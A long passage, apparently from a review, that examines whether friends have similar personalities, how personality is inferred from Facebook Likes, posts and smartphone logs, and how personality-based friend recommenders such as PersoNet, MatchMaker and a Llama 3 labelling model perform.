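A year earlier, the same research group had published a less encouraging result from the same students. *In the eye of the beholder* (Selfhout, Denissen and colleagues, 2009) compared whole personality profiles and found that students with similar profiles did not become closer over time. Students who thought they were alike did become closer, and closer friends came to see themselves as more alike. The two papers are compatible, since combining the three traits that seemed to matter with two that didn't weakens the overall effect. But testing traits one at a time makes a chance finding more likely, so it matters whether other studies find the same three.

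Other studies have mostly not matched the Utrecht results. *Homophily in Personality Enhances Group Success Among Real-Life Friends*, a study of 25 groups in a European fraternity, found that similarity in neuroticism and conscientiousness predicted who grouped together, though neither trait made a difference in Utrecht. Yan, Yang and Zhang (2022), in *Personality traits, self-efficacy, and friendship establishment*, found that small groups of friends at a Chinese college formed more around complementary personalities than similar ones. They also cite a study in which agreeable adolescents tended to stay friends with disagreeable ones. The popularity of agreeable people is also uncertain. De Matos Fernandes, Bakker and colleagues (2025), in *How do personality traits affect the formation of friendship and preference-for-collaboration networks?*, followed 95 students using the same kind of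 model as the Dutch study. They found that agreeable students were less likely to connect with their peers, while open students made more friends and were more popular.

These samples are small and their settings differ, so some disagreement is to be expected. Yang, Nelson and colleagues' *Friends’ Personality Similarity and Its Association With Friendship Well-Being*, which appeared in June 2026, used a much larger sample of 371 groups of four friends, who rated themselves and one another. *New psychology study challenges a major assumption about why we bond* (Dolan, 2026) reports that friends' self-ratings correlated between 0.05 and 0.10 on four traits, most strongly on openness, but did not correlate significantly on extraversion. At a correlation of 0.10, someone whose friend is above average on a trait has about a 53% chance of being above average too.

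The Dutch weights imply a slightly higher correlation between friends. If friendships are rare and scores are normally distributed, a preference as strong as the one for similar agreeableness would produce a correlation of roughly 0.17. That is still weak, and differences between the samples could easily explain the gap.

Yang's team also tested whether similar friends were happier with each other. They found no peak in satisfaction where two friends' scores were equal, for either actual or perceived similarity. People were more satisfied with friends they saw as agreeable and conscientious, whatever their own personalities. The participants were mostly women of about 19 who had been friends for three and a half years on average, so the study can't show whether dissimilar pairs had already drifted apart.

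Friends resemble each other in ways other than personality. *An exploratory study of perceived and actual similarity in extraversion* compared 30 pairs of friends among Japanese female students with 30 random pairs. The friends were no more similar on any Big Five trait, but their attitudes to breaking laws and to bad manners differed only about half as much as those of the random pairs. Friends who are similar in age and sex also seem to be slightly closer to each other, according to PsyPost's *Friends tend to be somewhat closer if their demographic characteristics are similar*.

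### Whether questionnaires hide the similarity

Youyou, Stillwell and colleagues (2017) argued in *Birds of a Feather Do Flock Together* that friends do have similar personalities, but that questionnaires conceal this because of the reference-group effect.

If circles of friends differ in their average extraversion, friends will tend to be alike. But if everyone judges themselves against their own circle, the questionnaire measures only how far each person is from their circle's average, so the similarity doesn't show up in the data. The Dutch students may not have had this problem at first, because they had only just met and did not yet share a circle.

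To avoid relying on people's judgements of themselves, the researchers estimated personality from Facebook Likes and from the wording of status updates. Among 46,483 friends, the scores correlated between 0.12 and 0.31, depending on the trait and the method. The correlations for romantic couples were higher, at 0.20 to 0.47. Stillwell said in the Association for Psychological Science's *Couples, Friends Show Similarity in Personality Traits After All* that when questionnaires measure personality, "couples are no more similar than strangers".

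Friends' digital footprints can be alike for reasons unrelated to personality. They recommend bands to each other, like the page of the same local café and pick up each other's slang. Software that infers trait scores from Likes will give two people similar scores if they like the same pages, whatever the reason.

A calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose inferred scores correlate 0.5 with the true trait. If one friend's errors are unrelated to the other's trait, then

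correlation between friends' inferred scores = 0.25 × correlation between their traits + 0.75 × correlation between their errors

If friends' personalities were unrelated but their errors correlated 0.3, their inferred scores would correlate about 0.23, well within the published range. If the errors were unrelated, the traits would have to correlate 0.48 to produce even the lowest published figure, and no trait correlation could produce the highest. Assuming a higher accuracy of 0.7 lowers the required trait correlations to between 0.24 and 0.63, still much higher than other studies have found. So shared footprints probably account for part of the result, unless the inferred scores are very accurate. Youyou's team could fairly reply that accuracy is hard to judge when the only measure to check it against is the questionnaire they distrust.

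Researchers can reduce the overlap by removing pages that both friends like, or by scoring one friend from Likes and the other from writing. Some overlap would remain, since two friends who climb together may like different climbing pages and both write about climbing. Removing everything that friends share would also remove some real similarity, because personality affects where people go and whom they meet. *The Company You Keep*, by Laakasuo, Rotkirch and colleagues, used a survey of 12,098 British adults and found that a close friend of someone high in openness had a 47% chance of living at least five miles away, compared with 37% for someone low in openness.

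### From existing friends to introductions

Even if friends were as alike as the Facebook figures suggest, a matching service could not conclude that similar strangers will become friends. Suppose a town has a chess club and a salsa club, and people make friends at random within their own club. If the chess players are quieter on average, friends across the town will have similar extraversion scores, although nobody prefers similar people. A service that introduced two equally quiet strangers would do no better than one that paired people at random, but it might do better by telling them both about the chess club.

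Friends can also be similar because they grow more alike, or because dissimilar friends drift apart. Similarity would be useful for introductions only if people prefer similar people or get on better with them. The Dutch study is the best evidence here of such a preference, because the students had not chosen their groups. But they saw the same people every week for months and could pick their friends from a whole class, while someone introduced to a stranger by an app may have one evening to decide. A direct test, adapted from the experiment that Finkel and colleagues proposed for eHarmony, would randomly pair strangers with similar or dissimilar people and count the friendships some months later.

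A service could also increase perceived similarity without measuring anyone's personality, by telling two people what they have in common before they meet. This might well help, as OkCupid's false match percentages did, but it would also help badly matched pairs.

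## Reading personality from likes, words and phones, 2007 to 2020

myPersonality was a Facebook app that let people take personality tests and share the results with friends. Its owner was David Stillwell, a researcher at Cambridge University's Psychometrics Centre. About 4.5 million people installed it between 2007 and 2012, according to Park, Schwartz and colleagues (2014), in *Automatic Personality Assessment Through Social Media Language*. They agreed to let researchers use their answers anonymously, and some also gave the app access to their Likes and status updates. (A Like is a click that records a user's approval of something on Facebook, such as a band, a brand or a joke.)

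Software that infers personality has to learn from examples. To learn which Likes go with extraversion, it needs both a list of Likes and a completed personality questionnaire from each of many people. myPersonality collected these pairs cheaply, presumably because users were curious about their own results.

Large samples mattered because most words and most Likes are rare. Earlier studies of language and personality had used samples such as 406 bloggers or 167 Facebook users. In *Personality, Gender, and Age in the Language of Social Media*, Schwartz, Eichstaedt and colleagues (2013) checked how much a small sample would miss. They drew random samples of myPersonality users and looked for language features, such as words and phrases, that men and women used at different rates. They found none in a sample of 50 people, 7 in a sample of 500, 1,489 in one of 5,000 and 13,152 in one of 50,000.

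The app's users were not typical of the public. In the main studies their average age was between 23 and 26, about 62% were women, and all had chosen to take a personality test on Facebook.

### From Likes to a personality score

Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013), in *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*, used data from 58,466 American users of the app. They began with a table with one row for each user and one column for each thing a user could like, where a cell held 1 if the user had liked that thing and 0 if not. The users had liked more than nine million different things, most of them liked by only one or a few users. They dropped anything liked by fewer than 20 users, which left 55,814 columns. About 99.7% of the remaining cells were zeros.

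The table had more columns than there were people with personality scores (54,373), so a regression could have found weights that fitted those people perfectly but were useless for anyone else. The researchers therefore used singular value decomposition to reduce the columns to 100 components. Each component is a weighted combination of Likes that tend to occur together, much as each of the Big Five is a weighted combination of trait words. If one component has heavy weights for anime, manga and Minecraft, a user who likes only anime and another who likes only manga will both score high on it, although they have no Like in common.

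The 100 components accounted for only 28% of the variance in the table, but some of them were very informative about personality. Adding the third component raised the correlation for openness from 0.1 to 0.4.

The next step was a linear regression for each trait:

predicted score = α + β₁C₁ + β₂C₂ + ... + β₁₀₀C₁₀₀

Each C is the user's position on one component. Fitting the regression sets α and the β weights so that the predictions are as close as possible to the questionnaire scores. Anyone who has these values can then use a person's Likes to predict their score, even if that person never took the questionnaire.

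Finally, the researchers tested the predictions on people whose scores they had not used to fit the regression. They divided the users into ten equal groups, fitted it on nine and predicted the scores of the tenth, then repeated this until they had predictions for everyone.

The predictions correlated 0.43 with the questionnaire for openness and 0.40 for extraversion. The correlations for the other three traits were about 0.3, and *Toward Psychoinformatics* gives the lowest as 0.29. By the formula for ordering pairs, the predictions would put 64% of pairs in the right order for openness and 59% for the least accurately predicted trait. On average, the predictions were about as accurate as the ratings Gosling's students gave each other after talking for 15 minutes, although the students did better on extraversion.

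Kosinski and colleagues wrote that Likes were roughly as informative about openness as the test score itself, because the estimate from Likes correlated 0.43 with the score, close to the test's retest correlation of 0.50. If we treat 0.50 as the test's reliability, the test score correlates about 0.71 with the underlying trait and the estimate from Likes about 0.61. So the claim is roughly right, but only because the test, with 20 items for all five traits, was so short that its retest correlation was poor. For the other traits, the estimates' correlations with test scores were only about half the retest correlations.

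Some of the most predictive Likes are easy to understand. Extraverts tended to like beer pong and cheerleading, while introverts tended to like programming and Terry Pratchett. People high in openness tended to like Oscar Wilde and Plato, while people low in it tended to like NASCAR and a page called "I don't read". Other Likes have no obvious explanation. For example, liking curly fries was among the best predictors of high intelligence. Such a link may depend on who saw the page at the time, so weights learned in 2012 could easily go out of date.

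### Sexual orientation and politics

The same 2013 study also predicted attributes that many people keep private, using logistic regression to estimate the probability that a person belonged to a group. The researchers measured accuracy by pairing one person from that group with one from a comparison group and counting how often the model gave the group member the higher probability.

| Groups compared | Pairs in the right order |
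|---|---|
| Black and white Americans | 95% |
| Men and women | 93% |
| Gay and straight men | 88% |
| Democrats and Republicans | 85% |
| Christians and Muslims | 82% |
| Lesbian and straight women | 75% |
| People whose parents separated before they were 21, and people whose parents stayed together | 60% |

Despite the 88% figure, most of the men the program flags as gay could be straight, because only 4.3% of the men in the sample were gay. Suppose a cut-off catches 80% of gay men and wrongly flags 20% of straight men, which is roughly consistent with the 88%. Among 1,000 men, the program would flag 34 of the 43 gay men and 191 straight men, so a flagged man would have about a 15% chance of being gay, not 88%.

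Kosinski and colleagues warned that even incorrect predictions could threaten a person's freedom or life. Avoiding explicitly gay groups would offer little protection. Fewer than 5% of the gay users had liked such groups, so the program relied mainly on popular Likes such as Britney Spears, each only weakly informative.

The percentages may be too high for people who keep their sexual orientation, religion and politics private. The researchers took this information from users' own Facebook profiles, and people who declare it there may like different pages from people who don't. This objection does not apply to the personality scores, which came from questionnaires. In *Predicting individual-level income from Facebook profiles*, Matz, Menges and colleagues (2019) also used Likes and status updates to predict the incomes of 2,623 Americans, with a correlation of up to 0.43.

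### Counting words in fixed categories

Psychologists were linking word use to personality well before Facebook. Their usual tool was Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), a program with lists of words that human judges had sorted into categories. The 2007 version had 64 categories, including articles, family, anger and the body. The program calculates the percentage of a person's words that fall into each category. If someone writes 4,000 words and 200 of them are "I", "me" or "my", the score for that category is 5%.

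In an early LIWC study in 1999, James Pennebaker and Laura King found that people high in neuroticism used more words such as "I" and "me", while extraverts used more positive words such as "great" and "happy". Results like these are easy to interpret, and the method works with fairly small samples because it pools rare words into common categories.

LIWC can only find what its judges thought to include. A study of bloggers found that agreeable people used the word "hug" more often, but LIWC had no category for physical affection. The program also ignores context, so it can't distinguish the negative "crude" in a student's essay from the neutral one in a report about crude oil.

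### Learning from open vocabulary

An open-vocabulary analysis takes its words from the data rather than from a list chosen in advance. Schwartz and colleagues took 15.4 million status updates by about 75,000 myPersonality users and extracted every word, emoticon and common phrase. Two or three words counted as a phrase only if they occurred together much more often than chance would predict. Suppose "happy" is one word in 1,000 and "birthday" one in 2,000. By chance, "happy birthday" would turn up about once in two million words. If it turns up once in 5,000, it is 400 times as common as expected, and the program keeps it.

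The researchers dropped words and phrases that fewer than 1% of users had written, which left 24,530. They also used latent Dirichlet allocation to sort words into 2,000 topics, one of which consisted of the days of the week. This method groups words that tend to appear in the same messages, without any information about what the words mean or who wrote them.

The researchers then tested whether each word, phrase or topic was correlated with each trait. They adjusted for age and gender because teenagers, for example, write about homework whatever their personality. With more than 20,000 features to test, some correlations would look significant by chance, so the researchers divided the significance threshold by the number of tests.

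Many of the results were unsurprising, such as neurotic people writing "depressed" and "sick of" more often. Among the new findings, introverts mentioned anime and manga more often and used Japanese-style emoticons, while emotionally stable people wrote more about basketball, snowboarding, church and meetings. An active life may make people calmer, or calm people may be more likely to take up activities like snowboarding.

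Open vocabulary also predicted personality better. Its predictions correlated with questionnaire scores at 0.31 to 0.41, compared with 0.21 to 0.29 for LIWC categories on the same data. That means about three or four more pairs of people ranked in the correct order per hundred.

Park and colleagues turned this into something closer to a personality test. They trained a model on 66,732 users and checked it on a separate group of 4,824. They condensed each user's 51,060 features to 5,106, much as Kosinski's team had condensed the Likes. They used ridge regression, which penalises large weights so that the model can't rely heavily on a word that happened to fit a few people.

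The average correlation between the estimates and the questionnaire was 0.38. It was 0.34 for users who took the 20-item version and 0.41 for those who took the 100-item version. The model was the same for both, so at least part of the difference probably comes from noise in the shorter questionnaire.

The inferred trait scores were more correlated with one another than the questionnaire scores were, at 0.29 on average compared with 0.19. Five inferred scores therefore contain less separate information than five questionnaire scores. This is a problem for matching because a single similarity in how two people write may make them look alike on several traits.

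In *Latent human traits in the language of social media*, Kulkarni, Kern and colleagues (2018) derived a new set of traits, other than the Big Five, directly from Facebook users' language.

### Software against friends and spouses

*Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans* (Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell, 2015) compared software's judgments of personality with those of people who knew the user. The 86,220 volunteers had completed a 100-item questionnaire. Estimates based on Likes correlated 0.56 with the questionnaire, while ratings by the volunteers' Facebook friends correlated 0.49. The estimates were better than those of 2013, probably in part because the questionnaire was longer.

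According to Science News' *Using Facebook ‘likes,’ computer pegs people’s personalities*, the software needed 70 Likes to be more accurate than a friend, 150 for a family member and 300 for a spouse. The University of Cambridge's *Facebook's Infection* described the last result more cautiously, saying that only a spouse rivalled the computer. The median user in the 2013 sample had 68 Likes, so for that user the software would have been about as accurate as a friend and much less accurate than a spouse.

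The difference between 0.56 and 0.49 is also smaller than the headlines suggested. One of the paper's peer reviewers discussed it in *Does a Computer Know Your Personality Better Than Your Friends?*, published by Hogan Assessments, a company that sells personality tests. The reviewer calculated that if people rate themselves above average on a trait, the software will also rate them above average 78% of the time, and a friend will do so 74.5% of the time. These figures are too high if the scores are bell-shaped. The formula for ordering pairs then gives 69% for the software and 66% for a friend.

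The friends were also at a disadvantage because on myPersonality they rated each other on only two statements per trait, as few as in the TIPI. If their ratings were as reliable as the TIPI (0.72), a friend's full impression would correlate about 0.58 with the questionnaire, slightly more than the software's estimate did. Park and colleagues got a similar result, with correlations of 0.39 for their language model and 0.32 for friends. They blamed the short rating form for the friends' low correlation, and noted that people who know someone well usually reach 0.40 to 0.60.

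A more basic problem is that the study measured accuracy by agreement with what people said about themselves. The researchers had trained the software to predict those self-descriptions, using thousands of other people's questionnaires, whereas the friends had no such training. A friend who noticed that someone was less kind than they believed would count as wrong. Hogan Assessments' reviewer adds that a Like is itself a kind of self-description, so the study partly compared two ways people describe themselves.

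Youyou and colleagues had an answer to this, because they also tested how well each kind of score predicted other facts about a person. The software's scores predicted outcomes such as substance use, political attitudes and physical health better than friends' ratings did, and for some outcomes better than people's own ratings. This is good evidence that Likes contain useful information, but not necessarily that the software measures personality better. A score calculated from Likes may predict someone's politics partly because some of those Likes are political.

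For a matchmaker, the more useful finding may be how little the software's estimates and the friends' ratings overlapped. Friends' ratings still correlated 0.42 with the questionnaire after the researchers controlled for the software's estimates, and the estimates correlated 0.38 after they controlled for the friends' ratings. Each contained information about the person that the other lacked, so a service should do better using both than using either alone.

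### Behaviour recorded by phones

People choose what to like and post, often with an audience in mind. A phone also records things they do without much thought, such as when they first look at the screen in the morning. In *Predicting personality from patterns of behavior collected with smartphones* (2020), Stachl, Au and colleagues studied 624 volunteers in Germany who ran a research app on their own Android phones for 30 days.

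The app recorded calls, the length of text messages, location, app use, music, photos, battery charging and each time the screen turned on or off. It did not record names, phone numbers or the content of messages and calls. It stored contacts only in a scrambled form, which let the researchers count how many different people someone called. It logged about 25 million events, or roughly 1,350 per person per day.

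From these logs the researchers calculated thousands of variables, such as the average number of calls at night, and kept 1,821. The volunteers also took a 300-item questionnaire that measured the Big Five and 30 narrower facets. Random forests, the method that Joel and colleagues had used on speed dates, predicted the traits best. The researchers again tested the forests on people whose data had not been used to train them, and counted a trait as predictable only if the forest did clearly better than guessing the average for everyone.

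| Trait | Likes (Kosinski and colleagues) | Status updates (Park and colleagues) | Phone logs (Stachl and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.29 |
| Conscientiousness | About 0.3 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| Extraversion | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.37 |
| Agreeableness | About 0.3 | 0.35 | 0.05 (not predictable) |
| Neuroticism | About 0.3 | 0.35 | Not predictable as a whole |

The columns are only roughly comparable because the studies used different questionnaires and very different numbers of people. Stachl and colleagues had 624 volunteers, so each held-out group had only about 62 people, and the correlations typically varied by about 0.1 from group to group. The volunteers were young and well educated, with an average age of 24. The researchers expected larger samples and more kinds of data, including the content of messages, to give better predictions.

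Sociableness was the most predictable facet, at 0.40. People who made more calls, especially at night, tended to score higher on it. Conscientious people started and stopped using their phones earlier in the day and checked the weather more. People who loved order tended to unplug their phones with the battery more than 60% charged. Location data, which is among the most intrusive things a phone can record, added almost nothing.

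The logs predicted only two of neuroticism's six facets, carefreeness and self-consciousness. They predicted neither agreeableness nor any of its facets. One likely reason is that a call log records how often people talk but not how kindly. This is a serious gap for friend matching, because agreeableness mattered in both the Dutch friendship study and Yang's.

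## Friend recommenders that use personality, 2011 to 2025

Large social networks mostly suggest friends based on the social graph, the network of who is connected to whom, without considering personality. *Prediction of Preferred Personality for Friend Recommendation in Social Networks* (Neehal and Mottalib, 2019) reports that Facebook uses mutual friends, shared groups and who has searched for whom. Such suggestions have a large effect on people's networks. *Personality-aware followee recommendation algorithms* (Tommasel, Corbellini and colleagues, 2016) cites figures showing that Twitter's "who to follow" feature accounted for more than 13% of all connections on the site, and that more than 15% of users accepted one of its suggestions at least once a month.

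### How the social graph produces suggestions

The simplest method is to count mutual friends. A plain count favours people with many friends, so many measures adjust for this. Suppose Anna has 10 friends, Ben has 20, and they have 5 in common. The Jaccard index divides those 5 by the 25 different friends they have between them, which gives 0.20. The Sørensen index doubles the 5 and divides by 30, the sum of their friend counts, which gives 0.33.

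In 2003 Lada Adamic and Eytan Adar proposed a measure that also considers who the mutual friends are. Each mutual friend adds this much to the score:

1 / log(number of friends that person has)

A mutual friend with 10 friends therefore counts three times as much as one with 1,000. Two friends of someone with a small circle have probably met, while two friends of someone with 1,000 may live in different countries.

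Graph neural networks learn a measure from the data instead of using a fixed formula. Each user starts with a list of numbers, which may describe their profile or activity. In each round, the software combines each user's list with their friends' lists, so after two rounds the list also carries information about friends of friends. To score a pair of users, the software can multiply their lists entry by entry and add up the results. Training adjusts how the software combines the lists until pairs of friends tend to score higher than other pairs.

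A new user with no friends has no mutual friends with anyone, so the fixed formulas give every candidate a score of zero. A personality questionnaire should help most with this form of the cold-start problem. Asking for the user's phone contacts instead mainly finds people the user already knows, which is little help to someone who has just moved to a new city and wants to meet strangers.

### How the formula decides who is similar

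Once a service has trait scores, it needs a way to measure how alike two people are. In Dhelim and colleagues' survey, most personality-aware recommenders used the Pearson correlation, while others used cosine similarity or a distance measure.

The Pearson formula subtracts each person's own average from their five scores and correlates what remains, so it compares the shapes of two profiles and ignores their levels. Cosine similarity treats each person's scores as an arrow in five dimensions and measures the angle between the arrows. The distance formula adds up the gaps between the scores:

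similarity = 1 / (1 + √(Σ wₖ²(aₖ - bₖ)²))

Here aₖ and bₖ are the two people's scores on trait k, and wₖ is the weight the designer gives to that trait. Two people with identical scores have a similarity of 1.

Suppose three people have these scores on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Person | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
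| B | 4 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

The formulas disagree about who is more like A.

| Formula | A and B | A and C | Better match for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson | 1.00 | 0.00 | B |
| Cosine | 0.99 | 0.94 | B, narrowly |
| Distance, with equal weights | 0.18 | 0.37 | C |

B scores two points higher than A on every trait, so A is fairly quiet and calm while B is outgoing and anxious. Their Pearson correlation is still perfect, because both profiles rise and fall on the same traits. C is within one point of A on every trait, but C's profile has a different shape.

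Recommender systems took the Pearson formula from film ratings, where subtracting each person's average makes sense because some people rate everything generously. It makes less sense for personality, because the average of five different traits has no clear meaning. The result also depends on which end of a trait gets the high score. Some questionnaires score emotional stability instead of neuroticism, which changes each score in the last column of the first table to 6 minus that score. For the same three people, Pearson then gives -0.23 for A and B and 0.78 for A and C, so a recommender using it would suggest C to A. The distance formula gives the same results either way.

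Cosine similarity has a different weakness, which is that almost everyone looks alike, because all the scores are positive and so all the arrows point in roughly the same direction. The exact opposite of A would score 4, 5, 4, 3 and 4, and would still have a cosine similarity to A of 0.89. Tommasel, Corbellini and colleagues (2015), in *On the Role of Personality Traits in Followee Recommendation Algorithms*, also objected that two people can get a high score because they are close on a single trait. *Exploring the role of personality traits in followee recommendation* likewise recommends comparing traits individually, based on its data analysis.

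The distance formula is the best of the three for introducing people with similar personalities. It also lets a designer weight each trait according to evidence about how much it matters. A designer who trusted the Dutch friendship study could give conscientiousness and neuroticism a weight of zero, which would raise C's similarity to A to 0.50 and B's to 0.22.

### Combining personality with past choices

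In their comparison of personality models, Dhelim and colleagues combine personality with ratings like this:

overall similarity = α × trait similarity + (1 - α) × rating similarity

The weight α is high for a new user and falls as the system finds more people with similar ratings. If two people have a trait similarity of 0.9 but a rating similarity of 0.1, their overall similarity is 0.74 when α is 0.8 and 0.26 when α is 0.2.

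In a friend recommender, users rate other people. The system may recommend Ben to Anna because Cara, who is like Anna, gets on with Ben, even if Anna and Ben are not alike. This works only if people with similar personalities like the same people, for reasons other than those people's general popularity. In their speed-dating study, Joel and colleagues could not predict from questionnaires who would particularly like whom, which casts doubt on this approach, at least for first impressions in dating. Dhelim and colleagues tested their version on 1,229 readers of a news service, but agreement about news articles is weak evidence of agreement about friends.

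### Television characters, phones and questionnaires

In 2011, researchers at the MIT Media Lab first described Matchmaker, a system that recommended friends based on friendships between television characters. *MatchMaker* (Bian, Holtzman and colleagues, 2012) compared Facebook users' profiles with those of the characters. If two users resembled two characters who were friends in the show, the system suggested that the users become friends. According to the MIT Media Lab's project page, also titled *MatchMaker*, people in a user's network voted on the user's characteristics.

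This design has two advantages over the formulas above. It uses other people's judgements instead of the user's own, and it can pair people who are different but suit each other. But scriptwriters choose friendships that make good stories, and two people who argue entertainingly on television might find each other exhausting in real life. The project page gives no figures for how many suggestions led to friendships.

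Beierle, Grunert and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Psychometrics-based Friend Recommendations in Social Networking Services*, proposed recommending friends without trait scores, by having two phones compare how their owners used them, including the apps they opened most, the places they went and the music they played. If people with similar personalities use their phones in similar ways, this comparison could match them without identifying which habit reflects which trait. The method also doesn't need the social graph, because the phones could exchange the data directly, for example by Bluetooth, when their owners happened to meet. The researchers were building an Android prototype but had not yet tested it with users.

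Stachl and colleagues later found that phone logs did not predict agreeableness, so this plan could match two people with similar logs even if only one of them was kind. Similar logs may also come from similar timetables. Two nurses on night shifts would match well whatever their personalities, although being free at the same hours might itself help them become friends.

FAFinder, a friend recommender from 2020, compares Big Five scores using the Hellinger-Bhattacharyya distance, which is based on the square roots of the scores. A gap between 1 and 2 therefore counts for more than a gap between 4 and 5, for no obvious psychological reason. In the example above, the distance is 0.43 between A and C and 0.95 between A and B, so FAFinder's formula would select C if it used the scores as they stand. Dhelim and colleagues' survey describes the method but gives no accuracy figures.

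*PersoNet* (Ning, Dhelim and Aung, 2019) measured personality with a 60-item questionnaire and used both the Pearson formula and the combination of trait and rating similarity. According to the survey, which Ning and Dhelim co-wrote, PersoNet did better than a similar system based only on ratings, and its precision (the share of suggestions that are right) and recall (the share of right answers that the system finds) were acceptable for new users. This is modest support for using personality at sign-up. But a system based only on ratings is easy to beat for people who have barely rated anything, and the survey mentions no comparison with recommendations based on mutual friends.

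### A neural network for choosing types of friend

Neehal and Mottalib built a small neural network to predict what kind of friends a person would like. It took the person's scores on five personality traits and predicted, yes or no, whether they would want each trait in a friend. They trained it on 9,000 rows of data from the Facebook app myPersonality and tested it on the remaining 917, where it was about 83% accurate.

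The paper doesn't report how accurate a simple guess would have been. If 80% of people wanted agreeable friends, a program that always answered yes would be 80% accurate on that question without using any information about them.

The answers may also not record what friends people wanted. A myPersonality sample that the organisers of a 2013 research workshop distributed has the same number of rows, 9,917, each with five trait scores and five yes-or-no labels. The rows are status updates by only 250 people, and the labels record whether the writer scored high on each trait. If Neehal and Mottalib used this file, their network learned only to turn scores into "high" and "low". It would also have seen most of the test users during training.

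The recommendation step has a separate problem. The system selects people who want the same type of friend as the user, then ranks them by how close their scores are to the user's. Suppose Anna is an introvert who wants extraverted friends. The system finds others who want extraverted friends and puts the most introverted of them at the top, so Anna gets a list of introverts who also want extraverted friends. Neehal and Mottalib did not test this step. They estimated that a proper test would take three to six months, because it would involve checking whether users befriended the people the system suggested and how much they interacted afterwards.

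### Whom Twitter users follow

Tommasel and colleagues ran a more demanding test by comparing personality with the social graph. They collected 2.3 million tweets by 1,852 Twitter users and about a billion by the 545,286 accounts those users followed. They estimated personality from the tweets with an existing program, trained on student essays and conversations, that relied partly on LIWC word categories.

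For each user, the researchers mixed the accounts the user followed with twice as many random accounts the user did not follow. They then ranked the pool and counted how many of the top accounts the user followed. A random ranking would be right a third of the time.

The personality score did not compare candidates with the user. For each trait, it gave a candidate 1 point if their score fell within the middle half of the scores of the accounts the user already followed, and 0 otherwise. The average over the five traits was the match score. The researchers combined it with another score, based either on the content of tweets or on the graph:

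final score = (1 - w) × content or graph score + w × personality match

Personality improved the results when it was combined with a content score, which compared the tweets a user had retweeted or marked as favourites with those a candidate had written. Precision was usually highest when personality had a weight of 0.2. Combining personality with a graph score reduced precision for all four graph measures, including the Jaccard and Sørensen indices, though it fell least when personality had a weight of 0.1. Personality still helped a minority of users, those for whom the graph score alone had a precision below 0.66.

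The researchers also tried rules based on psychological studies of friendship, such as extra points when both people were extraverted. The rules improved the content-based results by 2% at most, and they reduced precision by up to 6% when combined with the graph.

Dhelim and colleagues report in their survey that adding personality can improve suggestions of whom to follow. They leave out the result for the graph, which matters more to a platform that already knows who is connected to whom. One explanation is that the graph already contains most of what personality could add. If Anna chooses friends partly for their personalities, and those friends do the same, the friends she shares with Ben are already some evidence of whether Ben would suit her.

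The way the researchers combined the scores may have made personality look less useful than it is. People who follow hundreds of accounts usually share only a small fraction of them, so graph scores tend to be small, while personality scores range from 0 to 1. For example, if one candidate has a graph score of 0.06 and another has 0.02, a personality weight of 0.1 reduces the first candidate's lead from 0.04 to 0.036. If the second candidate matches the user on two more of the five traits than the first does, they gain 0.04 and move ahead, although their overlap with the user is only a third as large. The researchers mention no rescaling to prevent this, and a much smaller weight might not have made the recommendations worse.

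The study also provides little evidence about new users, since everyone in it already followed at least ten accounts and had written at least ten tweets. The match score would not work for someone who followed nobody, because it depends on the personalities of the accounts the user follows.

### Llama 3 and Facebook friendships

*Disentangling the Factors Driving Friendship Formation* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) added personality to a much stronger graph method, using data on 8,326 Facebook users and 18,388 friendships. Llama 3, a language model from Meta, classified each user as having or lacking each of the Big Five traits. Its input was only a few LIWC statistics for each trait, not the users' posts. For openness, these were the number of words, the share of long words and the share of words about time.

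The researchers then made five smaller networks. The extraversion network, for example, kept only friendships between two users whom Llama 3 had labelled extraverted. They trained a version of SEAL, a method that learns from the pattern of connections around two people, on each network. The final model combined the five predictions, giving more weight to the traits that seemed most useful for a particular pair, and added a sixth prediction from the whole network.

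The table shows how often each model gave a higher score to a pair of friends than to a pair who were not friends.

| Model | Main information used | Correct comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Plain neural network | Word statistics, without the graph | 56% |
| Graph convolutional network, a basic graph neural network | Word statistics and connections | 64% |
| SEAL | The pattern of connections around each pair | 80.2% |
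| Li and colleagues' model | The same, split by Llama 3's trait labels | 81.3% |

The graph made far more difference than the trait labels, which added about one correct comparison per hundred. The labels seemed to help more at the top of the ranking. With them, the score for the 2,000 highest-ranked pairs rose from 0.56 to 0.64, and for the top 1,000 from 0.87 to 0.91. This score is probably the share of listed pairs who were friends. The researchers call it a hit rate, but a hit rate should not fall when the list gets longer.

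The labels probably did not measure personality. Li and colleagues did not compare them with a questionnaire, and the labels were very unevenly distributed. The extraversion network had 22,220 connections, while the emotional stability network had only 96. The first figure is larger than the total number of friendships, so the researchers presumably counted each friendship in both directions. In that case, about 60% of friendships were between two users labelled extraverted and about 0.3% were between two labelled emotionally stable. If friends shared labels only by chance, Llama 3 would have labelled about 78% of users extraverted and 5% emotionally stable.

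The improvement could also have come from the splitting itself. Combining several models often gives better predictions than using one, even if the division between them is arbitrary. The researchers could have checked this by giving users random labels in the same proportions and retraining the model. Without that check, the result shows that their more complicated model worked slightly better, but not that personality was the reason.

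### Predicting old ties and making new friends

The Twitter and Facebook studies are both offline evaluations, which test a recommender on records of what people have already done. The researchers hide or mix in known connections and see whether the software can pick them out. This takes few resources and lets them compare many methods on the same data, but it doesn't test whether the recommendations lead to new connections, which is the purpose of a friend recommender.

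Testing recommenders against existing connections tends to favour methods that use the graph. Some of these connections exist because the platform suggested them, and platforms base many of their suggestions on mutual friends. A method that also uses mutual friends will be good at finding these connections again. If a personality matcher suggests a stranger whom the user would have liked, the suggestion counts as a mistake. Tommasel and colleagues point out that such cases make precision look lower than it is. These cases affect every method, but probably personality matching more, because it can pick people from anywhere in the network.

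Other features of these tests also make all the methods look better than they would be in use. In the Twitter study, a third of the candidates were accounts the user followed. The average user followed 422 accounts, so a typical pool also contained 844 others. Suppose a method is right about 66% of the accounts in the top quarter of its ranking. That quarter would include about 209 accounts the user follows and about 108 of the 844 others, or 13%. On a site with a million accounts that the user doesn't follow, the same cut-off would include about 130,000 of them.

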